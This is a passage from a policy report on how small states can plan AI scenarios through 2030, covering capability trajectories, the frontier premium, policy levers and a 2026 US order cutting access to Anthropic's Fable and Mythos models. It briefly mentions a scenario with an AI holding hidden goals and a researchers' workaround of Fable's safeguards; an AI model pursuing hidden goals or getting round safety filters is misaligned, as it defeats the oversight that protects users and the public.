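People often measure the premium by how many months cheap models trail the best ones. But the same delay matters more when progress is faster. Suppose the length of task that the best models can complete doubles every seven months. If open-weight models are 12 months behind, the best models can handle tasks about 3.3 times as long as open-weight models can. If the doubling time falls to four months with the same delay, that ratio rises to 8. To keep it at 3.3, open-weight developers would have to cut their delay to just under seven months.

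Winter-Levy and colleagues acknowledge that the two axes are related, since scaling with huge amounts of compute could both speed up progress and favour the leading country. They add that the world may move from one quadrant to another. A model from RAND, an American research organisation, compares rival blocs by how advanced their AI is, how widely they have deployed it, and how much hardware and capital they have built up. The blocs converge under some conditions, while under others leaders reinvest their gains and the gap becomes permanent. In *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* (2026), a podcast interview, Leicht expects the gap to compound by default. Fast progress with a large premium is therefore probably more likely than a matrix with four equal squares would suggest.

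The premium also depends on the kind of work. Suppose that 5,000 of the example state's officials handle complicated cases and 45,000 do routine work, and that each gives an AI model 20 tasks a month. The best model gets 90% of the complicated cases right and an open-weight model gets 60%. On routine work, the best model gets 99% right and the open-weight model 98%. If each mistake takes an hour to fix, using the open-weight model adds 30,000 hours of corrections a month on the complicated cases and 9,000 on the routine work, even though nine times as many officials do the routine work.

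The matrix leaves out two things that matter to a buyer, the first being whether the leading country wants to sell. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* distinguishes between a world where AI's value is mainly military and one where it is mainly economic. In the military case, a great power can keep its systems to itself without losing much, but in the economic case it gains from a lead only by spreading AI through its own economy and ideally those of its allies.

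A small state's options also depend on how many companies sell frontier AI. *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) offers an alternative matrix based on how interchangeable AI models become and how much capital it takes to build one. In its "Brent Crude AI" scenario, frontier models are as interchangeable as oil, but only a few very large companies can afford to produce them. A country could then switch suppliers easily but would have very few to choose from.

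### The OECD and the Centre for Future Generations

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a paper for the OECD by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), concentrates on what AI can do and leaves out markets and governments. It contains four trajectories, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. In the first, AI in 2030 is about as capable as in 2025. It does some tasks that take people hours, but it makes things up too often to be reliable and needs a lot of supervision. The other three closely resemble the UK trajectories, including the month-long tasks in the middle one.

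That resemblance is weaker confirmation than it looks, because Hobbs, who drafted the OECD paper, is also one of the outside experts the Government Office for Science thanks for contributing. A small state should treat the two as versions of one account.

The OECD mainly adds detail. It rates AI on nine abilities, including language, social interaction, problem solving and physical manipulation, on a scale where 5 means human level. In late 2024, the best systems scored 2 or 3 on all nine. Hobbs and colleagues also describe variants in which some abilities lag, such as "Digital-Only AI" and "Socially-Limited AI". A country can match these variants to its economy. Progress in language and problem solving would hit an exporter of accounting services hard, but a country that depends on beach tourism would be affected less until robots could clean hotel rooms.

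The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, is the most open about its method. Its report *The future of AI* presents five scenarios that range from a new AI winter, when progress and investment dry up, to an intelligence explosion. According to its account of the method, the team listed 25 factors and kept nine, dropping those that mostly cause the others or mostly result from them. It dropped job losses because they result from how autonomous AI becomes. That is reasonable for a study of what drives AI's development, but job losses are what a labour ministry cares about most.

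Each of the nine factors is a yes-or-no question with a threshold, such as whether AI agents can speed up the whole process of AI research at least threefold. Nine questions give 512 combinations, and the four exclusions the Centre lists reduce these to 210. Narrowing those to about ten groups, and then to five scenarios, took judgement, and the Centre admits that people judge plausibility and relevance differently.

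Two of the Centre's published exclusions look wrong for a small state. The first removes worlds with powerful open-weight models and no large-scale misuse. The Centre does not consider such worlds unlikely, but left them out to keep the set small and because misuse matters more to policymakers. For a small state, that combination would be the best available insurance against losing access to closed models. The second removes worlds with no AI treaty where one developer is a year ahead of all others but America is less than a year ahead of China. Those conditions contradict each other if the leading developer is American, but both can be true if it is Chinese, so the rule also removes a world that a small state buying Chinese AI would want to examine.

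| Source | What a small state can take from it | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Government Office for Science | Whole worlds built from six factors; the same AI with different effects on jobs | Its consequences are British; no world with strong AI and low adoption |
| Winter-Levy and colleagues | The gap between the best AI and the AI a country can count on | Jobs, and how willing the leading country is to sell |
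| Hobbs and colleagues | Nine separate abilities to match with local occupations | Access and price; evidence ends in October 2025 |
| Centre for Future Generations | Explicit thresholds and exclusions that others can check | Degrees between yes and no; evidence ends in April 2025 |
| Gahntz | Who supplies AI and who profits from it | The pace of progress |

### The slow trajectories and AI progress in 2026

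The OECD's stalled trajectory has already turned out to be wrong. Evidence up to October 2025 could not rule out a plateau at roughly the level AI had reached by then, but AI has improved a great deal since.

METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own, measures the length of software tasks that models complete about half the time, based on how long a person would need. The Government Office for Science quotes METR's figures of about 4 minutes in March 2024 and 12 hours in February 2026. That is a 180-fold increase in 23 months, or a doubling roughly every three months. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, the February 2026 figure would have been about 40 minutes. These figures are hard to reconcile with a plateau, but they do not transfer directly to work in a tax office, because they cover software tasks with checkable results and a model that succeeds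 half the time still needs supervision.

Scores on general tests of knowledge and reasoning have also risen. *Humanity's Last Exam* is a collection of very hard questions from many disciplines. When Phan and colleagues published it in January 2025, the best model scored 8%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, from November 2026, reports that a model with access to tools scored 74.2% on the same test.

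Mathematics has changed most. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, and withdrew three of the manuscripts a day later, as Retraction Watch reported. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* reports that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly after a single prompt, so it made headway on around 9%. Later that month, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI described the proof, which a computer has checked, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. In December, another OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology, as GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*.

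These results also already exceed part of the UK's slow trajectory, in which AI in 2030 supports scientific discoveries but cannot drive breakthroughs by itself. AI drove breakthroughs in mathematics by itself in 2026. The UK text lists mathematics among the fields where AI far outperforms experts on the middle trajectory, but leaves it off the equivalent list for the slow one.

The rest of the slow trajectory is still plausible. Mathematics is unusually easy to train AI for because a computer can check a proof, but no such check exists for a negotiation with a trade union or a decision to close a rural school. Progress could still slow in this kind of work, or employers could be slow to trust AI with it. A planner who wants a slow trajectory should therefore raise its starting point to what AI could do in December 2026 and let progress slow from there.

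Evidence about the speed of AI research also casts doubt on the middle trajectory. In November 2026, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, for which Anthropic provided internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. If AI speeds up its own development, extending the past trend in a straight line would underestimate progress.

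Outsiders can only partly check this estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The estimate is also some way from showing a take-off, for which the Centre for Future Generations set a threshold of a threefold speed-up of the whole research process. METR measured how quickly models improve at a particular kind of task. Compute could still limit progress. Epoch AI estimated in October that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter was growing 2.5-fold a year, compared with about sixfold in 2023. In the UK's middle trajectory, AI does a large share of AI research, but with diminishing returns as compute and good data run short.

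### What experts expect next

Many leaders of frontier labs think that models will keep improving predictably as developers add computing power and data. *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, says that if they are right, AI that surpasses people in every field could arrive within three to five years. Other researchers are more sceptical. Lab leaders know their own models best, but they also need to persuade investors.

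Some observers without a lab to promote have moved towards their view. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had expected superintelligence to take most of a decade or longer. Patel revised that forecast in November 2026 in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, and now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change.

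The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. He gave a median date of 2040 for full automation in a debate that Patel published the same month as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*.

Much depends on how far AI's success in mathematics and programming carries over to other work. Developers train reasoning by rewarding answers they can verify. According to Hobbs and colleagues, gains from this kind of training appear to spread less readily to other tasks than gains from the initial training on huge amounts of text. AI could soon take on ordinary management and professional work if these gains spread well, but otherwise it could be superhuman at proofs and still need help running a small office. The experts the OECD consulted had little confidence in their ability to predict the rate of progress, and neither the OECD nor the UK assigns probabilities to its scenarios.

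A planner doesn't have to settle the argument. Even Erdil sees about a 20% chance that, before 2029, AI will rapidly improve itself until it is better than any human expert, and governments build flood defences against far less likely events. The workshop behind *AI National Security Scenarios* similarly concluded that governments must prepare for a full range of scenarios, including human-level or superhuman AI within five years.

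### Which trajectories to keep

A small state should keep two or three capability trajectories. One is too few, because the plan then becomes a bet on a forecast. With five, ministries would spend their time on distinctions that hardly affect their decisions. For the example state, a sensible choice would be:

- a slow trajectory that starts from AI's abilities in December 2026
- a middle one in which AI can do most remote work by 2030
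- a fast one in which it outperforms experts at nearly all cognitive tasks.

The UK Government Office for Science summarises its three trajectories separately from its five stories, which makes the trajectories easy to borrow. This separation matters most for the fast trajectory, because officials who find an AI with hidden goals far-fetched may reject all of Take-Off, including the parts about jobs and access that do not depend on such an AI.

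The British health department chose similarly when it adapted the scenarios for health and social care. It kept Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, treated highly capable AI as a baseline, and asked how the health system would use it and who would benefit. A small state with little money has more reason to keep a slow trajectory as well, since it may not be able to afford to rebuild its services twice if AI agents perform worse than expected.

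At least one trajectory should make officials uncomfortable. A simple way to find it is to ask ministries which of the candidates they would rather leave out. In many governments this will be the fast trajectory, because no existing programme could cope with it, though a government that has just spent heavily on data centres may prefer to leave out the slow one.

The state should vary the frontier premium separately from the trajectory. Combining three trajectories with either a large or a small premium gives six possible worlds. The UK set lacks the combination of a fast trajectory and a large premium, where AI is very powerful but local firms can hardly use it. The state does not have to write up all six worlds, but it should consider each before dropping any.

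The last step is to go through the borrowed text and remove every national consequence. Transformation Economy shows how this works:

| What happens in the UK scenario | Treatment | What the example state does |
|---|---|---|
| From 2029, AI can automate most remote work | Keep | Uses the same description and date |
| Open-weight models trail the best by about 18 months | Keep as the large premium | Also tests a much shorter delay |
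| Two American companies supply most users | Keep | Checks which of its ministries and exporters rely on them |
| High energy prices and planning rules limit British data centres, so firms buy computing from Europe | Replace | Examines its own electricity supply and cloud contracts |
| Profits flow abroad and growth falls | Replace | Uses its own trade and tax figures |
| Only half of displaced workers find new jobs | Replace | Uses its own occupations, vacancies and record of retraining |

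The figure for displaced workers is the easiest to copy by mistake, because it looks like a fact about AI but is an assumption about British employers and workers. If 40,000 people in the example state lost their jobs, 20,000 of them would remain without work under the British figure. If four in five found new jobs, only 8,000 would.

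## Separating outside drivers from national policy levers

After choosing its global trajectories, a government has to decide what else can vary between scenarios. The scenarios should vary factors outside the government's control, such as the price of a foreign model, and leave open the choices it can make, such as how many people to retrain. If officials mix the two, they can no longer use the scenarios to choose between policies.

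### The XLRM framework

A well-established tool for this sorting is XLRM, which Lempert, Popper and Bankes explain in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), a RAND study of long-term planning. The letters stand for four kinds of information:

- X, exogenous uncertainties: factors outside the decision-makers' control that may still determine whether a strategy succeeds
- L, policy levers: the near-term actions that make up a strategy
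- R, relationships: the ways in which the uncertainties and the levers together produce results
- M, measures: the standards by which people judge those results.

The study applied XLRM to economic growth and the environment in the 21st century. The uncertainties included population growth and how quickly innovation reduces pollution. The only lever at first was a pollution tax. The relationships came from a computer model with 43 input parameters. Because people disagree about what makes a good outcome, the study ranked results in four ways, with and without the environment for rich countries alone, and with and without it for the whole world.

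The example state's decision about AI assistants is a smaller case. The uncertainty is the price, which could be €20 or €200 per official per month. The lever is whether to give assistants to all 50,000 officials or only to the 10,000 who would save the most time. For the relationships, suppose those 10,000 would each save 15 hours a month, the other 40,000 would each save 2.5 hours, and an hour is worth €30. The measure is the annual value of the time saved minus the annual cost of the assistants.

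| | €20 a month | €200 a month |
|---|---|---|
| Assistants for all 50,000 officials | €78 million gain | €30 million loss |
| Assistants for the 10,000 who save most time | €52 million gain | €30 million gain |

The government chooses the row, and foreign companies choose the column. A different measure could change the ranking. For example, a minister who cared mostly about how long citizens wait for a decision might buy assistants for everyone even at €200.

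RAND's list of outside uncertainties includes two that are easy to overlook because they look domestic. One is the cost and effectiveness of policies. A government that offers a course, for example, cannot decide how many people will finish it. The other is the behaviour of future decision-makers, including what they know and value. A government planning for 2030 may well face an election before then, and it cannot bind its successor.

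### The small open economy

Economists separate outside conditions from policy in a similar way when they model a small open economy, one that trades freely but is too small to affect world prices. If such a country doubles its coffee imports, the world price of coffee barely moves. Its government takes that price as given and decides how to respond. A tax or subsidy changes what people in the country pay for coffee, but not the world price.

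The example state is in this position when it buys AI. If it bought assistants for all its officials at €20 each a month, a lab would receive €12 million a year. Brookings expects five American competitors to make about 50,000 times that much in capital investment in 2026. No lab would change its prices or research plans for this customer.

The model fits AI less well in another respect, because its textbook version assumes that a small country can buy as much as it wants at the world price. Only a few companies develop frontier models, and Song and colleagues expect economies of scale to keep the number small. These companies, or the governments with authority over them, can refuse to supply one country while supplying its neighbour. This is a serious risk for a small state, but it also gives the state someone to bargain with, which a coffee importer facing a world market doesn't have. For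 AI, XLRM's division into uncertainties and levers therefore needs a third class, negotiable drivers, which are factors decided abroad that the government can influence by bargaining or by acting with other states.

### A test for each factor

Officials can sort most factors by asking whether the government could change them enough to matter, given its laws, its budget and the period of the scenario. A change matters if it would lead the government to choose a different policy. A factor that the government could change this much on its own is a lever. If it could do so only by bargaining with a foreign company or joining forces with other states, the factor is a negotiable driver. Any remaining factor is an outside driver.

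A factor can be entirely domestic and still not be a policy lever. Productivity is one example, because governments can influence it but can't set it directly. *Harnessing AI to boost Northern Ireland's productivity* (Donaldson, Jordan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Northern Ireland's productivity has been below the UK level for more than a century. The gap persisted through electrification, the mass-produced car and the internet, and is now 12%.

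Policy levers also take time to work. A government can build power stations, but one that takes eight years to build will not help by 2030. Improving the grid may be quicker. *Northern Ireland's Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), a consultation draft from the Executive Office, reports that the region loses more than 20% of its renewable generation because of grid constraints.

Some factors have to be split before the test gives a clear answer. "Model prices" can mean what a lab charges worldwide, which is an outside driver, or what a local firm pays after a government grant, which the government can change. Data centre construction also has to be split, because the government decides where a centre may be built and a foreign company decides whether to build one there.

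This is how the test comes out for the example state, with 2030 as the horizon:

| Factor | What the government could achieve by 2030 | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of AI capability | Nothing noticeable | Outside driver |
| Frontier premium | Nothing noticeable, though it can learn to use cheap models well | Outside driver |
| World price of models | Nothing noticeable | Outside driver |
| Foreign demand for the country's services | A little trade promotion; customers' own use of AI matters far more | Outside driver |
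| How workers and firms respond to policy | Better-designed schemes, but take-up remains uncertain | Outside driver |
| Foreign export rules on models and chips | An exemption or a quicker licence | Negotiable driver |
| Access agreements | Contracts with several labs, or a deal with their government | Negotiable driver |
| Regional regulation | A vote and allies inside the EU; very little outside it | Negotiable driver for EU members, otherwise outside driver |
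| Foreign investment in data centres | Terms that attract a company with other options | Negotiable driver |
| Adoption of AI by firms | Somewhat faster or slower adoption than the products alone would bring | Split between outside driver and lever |
| Data-centre siting | Planning permission and grid connections | Lever |
| Electricity supply | A better grid; most new power stations come later | Lever, but a slow one |
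| Public procurement | Which models ministries buy, and on what terms | Lever |
| Training | The number of places, the content and who pays | Lever |
| Tax | Rates and what they apply to, within treaties | Lever |
| Welfare | Who gets support, how much and for how long | Lever |

Whether a factor is an outside driver or a national policy lever can depend on the size of the country. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) recommends both public procurement and competition policy as tools for making AI benefit the domestic economy. Procurement is a lever even for a very small state, because any ministry can insist on a contract that lets it change supplier. Competition policy is only partly a lever, because the example state's competition authority could stop a local software reseller from overcharging but could not create another supplier of frontier models.

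Outside drivers vary between scenarios, while national policy levers stay at current policy until officials start testing alternatives. A negotiable driver should have one scenario in which the government gets its deal and another in which it doesn't, because the other side can refuse.

### Adoption

Adoption is the hardest factor to classify. Firms adopt AI when the products are good and affordable, which depends mainly on foreign developers, but grants, advice and regulation also affect firms' decisions.

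Northern Ireland's figures allow a rough comparison between a policy lever and an outside driver. Matrix, the region's independent science advisory panel, published a study of AI and work in September 2025. agendaNi's *AI and the future of work* reports that the study recommended a programme to build leaders' confidence and skills in AI, with 2,000 to 3,000 businesses taking part in the first year. Northern Ireland has more than 81,000 small and medium-sized businesses, according to the Foundation for Science and Technology's *AI and the Future of Work*. Even if all 3,000 participants adopted AI because of the programme, the adoption rate would rise by less than four percentage points. The Foundation also reports that AI use in the American workforce rose from 30% to 46% in six months. A share of workers is not directly comparable with a share of firms, and the programme could grow after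 its first year. Still, better products can probably raise adoption much more than a programme of this kind.

The distinction between outside drivers and national policy levers affects how ministers should read economic estimates. Matrix estimated that AI would contribute £0.2 billion to Northern Ireland's output by 2030 with cautious adoption and £3.7 billion with accelerated adoption. Ministers who attributed the whole £3.5 billion difference to good adoption policy would greatly overestimate what their policies could do.

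The solution is to put adoption under current policy into the scenarios and add the effect of new policy later. Suppose the scenarios for the example state assume that, under current policy, 35% of firms would use AI by 2030 if the products improved slowly and 65% if they improved fast. To test a grant scheme that would add 8 percentage points in the fast scenario, the government would compare 65% with 73%.

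Governments also have more power to slow adoption than to speed it up. They can ban an AI tool from hospitals within months, but they can't make hospitals use it well by passing a law. Planners who write a scenario with low adoption should therefore specify whether the cause is the products, the firms or the country's own rules, since the government can quickly change only the rules.

### Levers shared within the EU

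An EU member can vote on the rules that govern AI in its own market. Most EU laws need the support of at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population, and a country of 2 million people has about 0.4% of that population. So for a small member, EU regulation is a driver it can negotiate but not control, and the country's influence depends mostly on its allies.

A small state outside the EU may have to follow the same rules to sell there, even though it has no vote on them. According to agendaNi, Matrix found significant uncertainty about which AI act will apply in Northern Ireland, because the region lies between the UK and EU systems. Businesses there need a scenario for each set of rules.

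Members can also share resources that the smaller ones could not afford alone. *Programmable Sovereignty*, a Portulans Institute paper, cites the EuroHPC supercomputing programme as a precedent for a wider group of countries to pool computing power, so that each could reverse its dependence on foreign suppliers if it had to. Brookings similarly recommends pooling whatever requires scale while each country keeps control of how it uses AI. For a small state, a share of such a system is a negotiable driver, because the partners must agree on what to build and who can use it.

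EU membership also restricts some national levers. A member generally needs the European Commission's approval to give a data centre a large subsidy, and it must open most large public contracts to bidders from other member states. Two countries with the same population and income can therefore have different tables.

### Hosting infrastructure

A country that hosts valuable infrastructure may gain some influence over foreign export rules. *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* argues that American companies with expensive data centres in allied countries would have a strong reason to protect those investments. If Washington tried to cut off those countries' access to AI models, the companies would lobby for exemptions without the host countries having to threaten anyone.

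A small state's influence depends heavily on the size of the investment. If a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $40 billion, a 100-megawatt centre in the example state would cost roughly $4 billion. That is a big project for the country, but less than 0.6% of what the five American competitors will probably invest this year. The owner would prefer to keep the site running, but might not risk a quarrel with Washington over it. Ten small states with one centre each could make a stronger case together, particularly if the owners could not easily move the work elsewhere.

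The country's alternatives also matter. Allas (2026) compares sovereignty in *AI and sovereignty* to insurance against a supplier cutting a country off. Unlike ordinary insurance, some of it is useful even if the cut-off never comes, because domestic capability brings knowledge, skills and bargaining power. Allas also argues that countries usually have substitutes, though these are more expensive or lower in quality. A government that could move most of its work to an open-weight model would lose less by walking away from a bad deal. Such models can be quite good. Rohozinski notes in *Sovereignty by Download* that Kimi K2.6, a free Chinese model, briefly led one ranking of open-weight models in April 2026.

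A small state cannot change the frontier premium, but the premium affects how well the state can bargain over the things it can change. The government can refuse poor terms if the premium is small, but may have to accept them if it is large. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht recommends preparing for this with several import deals and some national capability below the frontier.

### Two errors to avoid

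The first error is to treat an outside driver as a constant, as Singapore's economic review did with access to frontier models. This error is easy to miss because a constant often doesn't appear in the plan. To find it, planners can check that each outside driver in the table takes at least two values across the scenarios. If every scenario priced assistants at €20 a month, nobody would find out that buying them for all officials loses money at €200. There may be good reasons to hold a driver constant, but someone should write them down.

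The second error is to use a policy lever as a scenario axis, meaning one of the uncertainties whose extremes define the set. If planners build four scenarios from fast or slow AI progress and generous or meagre unemployment benefits, they describe only two outside worlds, each of them twice. The benefits axis takes the place of something the government can't decide, such as the frontier premium. Planners also can't test benefit levels that the scenarios have already fixed, which is why the UK left new national policy out of its set.

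### Northern Ireland's 2030 exercise

The Matrix study is a good test of the second error. Northern Ireland is part of the UK and not a state, but its population of about 1.9 million makes it almost the same size as the example state. The consultants who ran the exercise describe their method in Firetail's *AI and the Future of Work in Northern Ireland*. They drew up a list of 12 drivers from existing research and interviews. People from industry, universities and government then chose two that were both highly influential and highly uncertain. One was whether adoption would be gradual or rapid. The other was whether the skilling, reskilling and adaptation of the workforce would keep pace with AI. Together they gave four scenarios for 2030:

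| | Skills keep pace | Skills gap grows |
|---|---|---|
| **Rapid adoption** | Titanic Leap | AI Stampede |
| **Gradual adoption** | Crafted Catching Up | Slow-Lane Spiral |

Matrix recommended a retraining programme for displaced and vulnerable workers and a new AI skills certificate. Skilling is therefore both a condition the government must prepare for and part of the recommended response. If officials test the retraining programme in Titanic Leap, the workforce has already adapted and hardly needs it. In AI Stampede, the skills gap grows by definition, so the programme cannot close it. The selection method made this overlap likely, because training is both influential and uncertain, and the method did not consider who controls each driver.

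The choice is defensible, however, because governments do not control skills alone. Donaldson and colleagues link skills mainly to individual employees, business performance to firms, and policy to government. Employers may not do their part. Lewis Silkin's *The AI skills gap in Northern Ireland* (2026), a law firm's survey of 66 HR leaders and senior decision-makers, found that they worried more about skills than about getting the right AI tools, but that their spending did not fully reflect this. Almost one in five people aged 16 and over also start with no digital skills, according to the Executive Office.

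The scale of the problem also supports this choice. *At last! A Government backed Paper all about AI in Northern Ireland* (Phillips, 2025) reports Matrix's estimate that AI could reshape work equivalent to 110,000 to 200,000 jobs. The skills certificate's target is 15,000 workers by its third year, or between 7.5% and 14% of that number, so most of the adaptation would have to happen outside the scheme. But this target is only Matrix's proposal, and a government doing everything in its power could train more people.

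It also matters who the scenarios are for. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* combines advances in AI with trends in talent and addresses corporate strategy. No single company can decide how skilled a country's workforce will be, so workforce skill is an outside driver for companies. Northern Irish firms can use the Matrix scenarios in the same way. The Matrix study was also meant to spur people to act. The Department for the Economy's launch press release, *Archibald* (2025), quotes the study's chair, Tom Gray, as wanting the region to be "owners of our future, not bystanders to global change". Scenarios that show the results of good and bad choices suit that purpose well.

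These arguments justify an axis for how workers and employers respond to training, which RAND's category of policy effectiveness covers, but not one for skilling as a whole. Skilling also includes the budget, the courses and the number of places, all of which the government chooses. The government is also responsible for the quality of its planning. Slugger O'Toole's *Can Northern Ireland's AI strategy deliver* (2026) criticises the August draft because many of its actions have no named owner, budget or deadline. If the skills gap grew for that reason, the government could hardly blame outside forces.

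Splitting the axis lets the government test retraining as a policy again. Suppose the example state pays for 20,000 places at €5,000 each, or €100 million. In a responsive world, 70% of people finish the course and 60% of those find suitable work, so the programme places 8,400 people at a cost of about €11,900 per person placed. In an unresponsive world, both rates are 40%, so it places 3,200 people at about €31,300 each. The government can then compare the programme with other uses of the money in both worlds.

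The Matrix exercise also comes close to the first error. According to the Foundation, the study projected AI's impact to 2030 from current capabilities and adoption trajectories. Neither axis directly varies how capable AI becomes, what it costs or whether Northern Ireland can get it. Yet much of the region's foreign investment has gone into back-office work, which is highly exposed to automation, and its law and accountancy firms sell to clients elsewhere who will probably expect AI to lower their bills. A foreign company could automate its Belfast operation while local firms adopted AI gradually and local workers kept their skills up to date. On the Matrix axes, that would count as Crafted Catching Up. If the pace of AI capability replaced skilling as an axis, the same events would appear in a scenario about fast progress abroad, and officials could test the retraining programme against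 them.

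## Access to foreign AI models

A country can lose access to a foreign AI model overnight, as the whole world did in June 2026, or gradually, as prices rise or the supplier puts other customers first. A scenario has to specify whether the loss is sudden or gradual, who loses access and for how long. The June episode is the best evidence for all three.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

Anthropic's Mythos models are exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so the company first offered them only to selected organisations that would use them for defence. About 50 had access from early April. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries would get access once they met the company's security requirements. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*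 includes a Financial Times list of 14 of those countries. Only two of them, Switzerland and New Zealand, have fewer than 10 million people. Anthropic chose partners whose failure would be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A power company in the example state of 2 million people would rank low by that measure, even if it badly needed the model.

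On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of partners. The two share an underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards. Three days later, the US Commerce Department told the company by letter that it needed a licence before it could give any foreign national access to either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The letter did not explain the security concern in detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) says Anthropic had 90 minutes' notice. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone but kept its older models available.

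The cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the workaround made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or pull the model. Anthropic considered the finding minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested could reproduce the one attack demonstrated in the Amazon report, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model outside the US government's control. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. Whichever side was right, foreign customers had not caused the problem and could not fix it.

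The government relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June, it exempted certain trusted partners and their foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. Those partners were US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June, Commerce withdrew the licence requirement for both models in a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July through Anthropic's own services, with the big cloud companies to follow. Mythos 5 returned for the US organisations, while Anthropic was still talking to the government about its international partners.

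Fable was also slightly worse for ordinary work when it returned. A new safety filter blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it stopped more harmless requests than before during routine programming and passed them to an older model. A ministry that had tested the original Fable on its own code would have had to repeat those tests on the new version.

A similar obstacle delayed the broad release of OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6. On 26 June, the company released it only to a small group whose names it had shared with the US government. The Next Web (2026) reported that the group had about 20 members and that the government had approved each one. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI describes the limit as a short-term step taken at the government's request. It objects to making such a process the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from "global partners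 who need them". The government cleared a broad launch by 8 July.

### Notice, contracts and alliances

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a notice to one company that a particular export now needs a licence. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains that such a letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation requires. Commerce had used these letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model. The letters are private, so a foreign government may learn of one only when its services stop working. They often precede broader public restrictions, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

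The legal basis was doubtful. For years, Commerce had not treated the remote use of American software as an export, and companies relied on its published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014. Someone who sends Fable a question gets an answer but never sees the model's parameters or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* therefore calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as a release of the technology. In January, the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought Commerce did not yet have this power.

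US litigation would have done little to help a small state at the time. An American customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, 11 days after the models were shut off and a week before the government lifted the order. A government that hopes a US court will restore access should assume that the ruling will come too late for hospitals that rely on the models.

Contracts usually gave customers no remedy either. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that ordinary continuity plans cover a supplier that fails, but here the supplier was working normally and the law barred it from serving its customers. At best, a contract can specify what the customer gets if access is cut off, such as a refund or an older model at the same price.

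The order at first gave allies no exemption. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. Christakis replies in *The Anthropic episode* that the order should not be read as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe or any other ally. Christakis is probably right about the intent, since the dispute was about one model's safeguards and Americans lost the model too. But intent matters less to the country that loses the service, and when access was restored in stages, US organisations got it back first.

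The 18-day withdrawal is a mild precedent for two reasons. First, Fable had been on sale for only three days, so few organisations can have depended on it, although some had built it into their work and had to stop mid-task. The same order against a model that ministries had used for a year would do far more damage. Second, Americans lost access too, so they had strong reason to want the model back. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to consider whether they need controls to check users' nationality. If labs install such controls, a future order could cut off only foreigners, and there would be less domestic pressure to end it.

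### The unpublished testing framework

The executive order President Trump signed on 2 June called for a voluntary process in which the US government examines the most capable models before release. It explicitly stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that the government sees these models before any other trusted partner, and that a classified threshold determines which models are covered.

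By mid-July, officials were also choosing which companies could use the newest models, according to a CNBC story carried in ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official told CNBC that the administration does not approve private companies' releases. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that in practice it does, because after June every lab knows what may happen if it declines a request. The think tank opposes the administration on much else, but OpenAI's account of its own release supports this argument.

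The Trump administration reportedly finished its detailed AI testing framework in early August and kept it secret. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that it was still secret in November. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists what outsiders still don't know, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops labs from sharing models with other governments. The second question matters most to a small state, because if the framework does restrict sharing, the state's cybersecurity agency could reach an agreement with a willing lab and still have to wait for Washington to allow it.

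Because of this secrecy, planners also have to infer their country's position from a few cases, since they cannot work it out from the rules. The delays in those cases have so far lasted from 12 days to a few months. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the United States still lacks a trusted way to evaluate such risks and a proportionate response when it finds one. The next alarm could therefore easily lead to another emergency order.

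### Other ways to lose access

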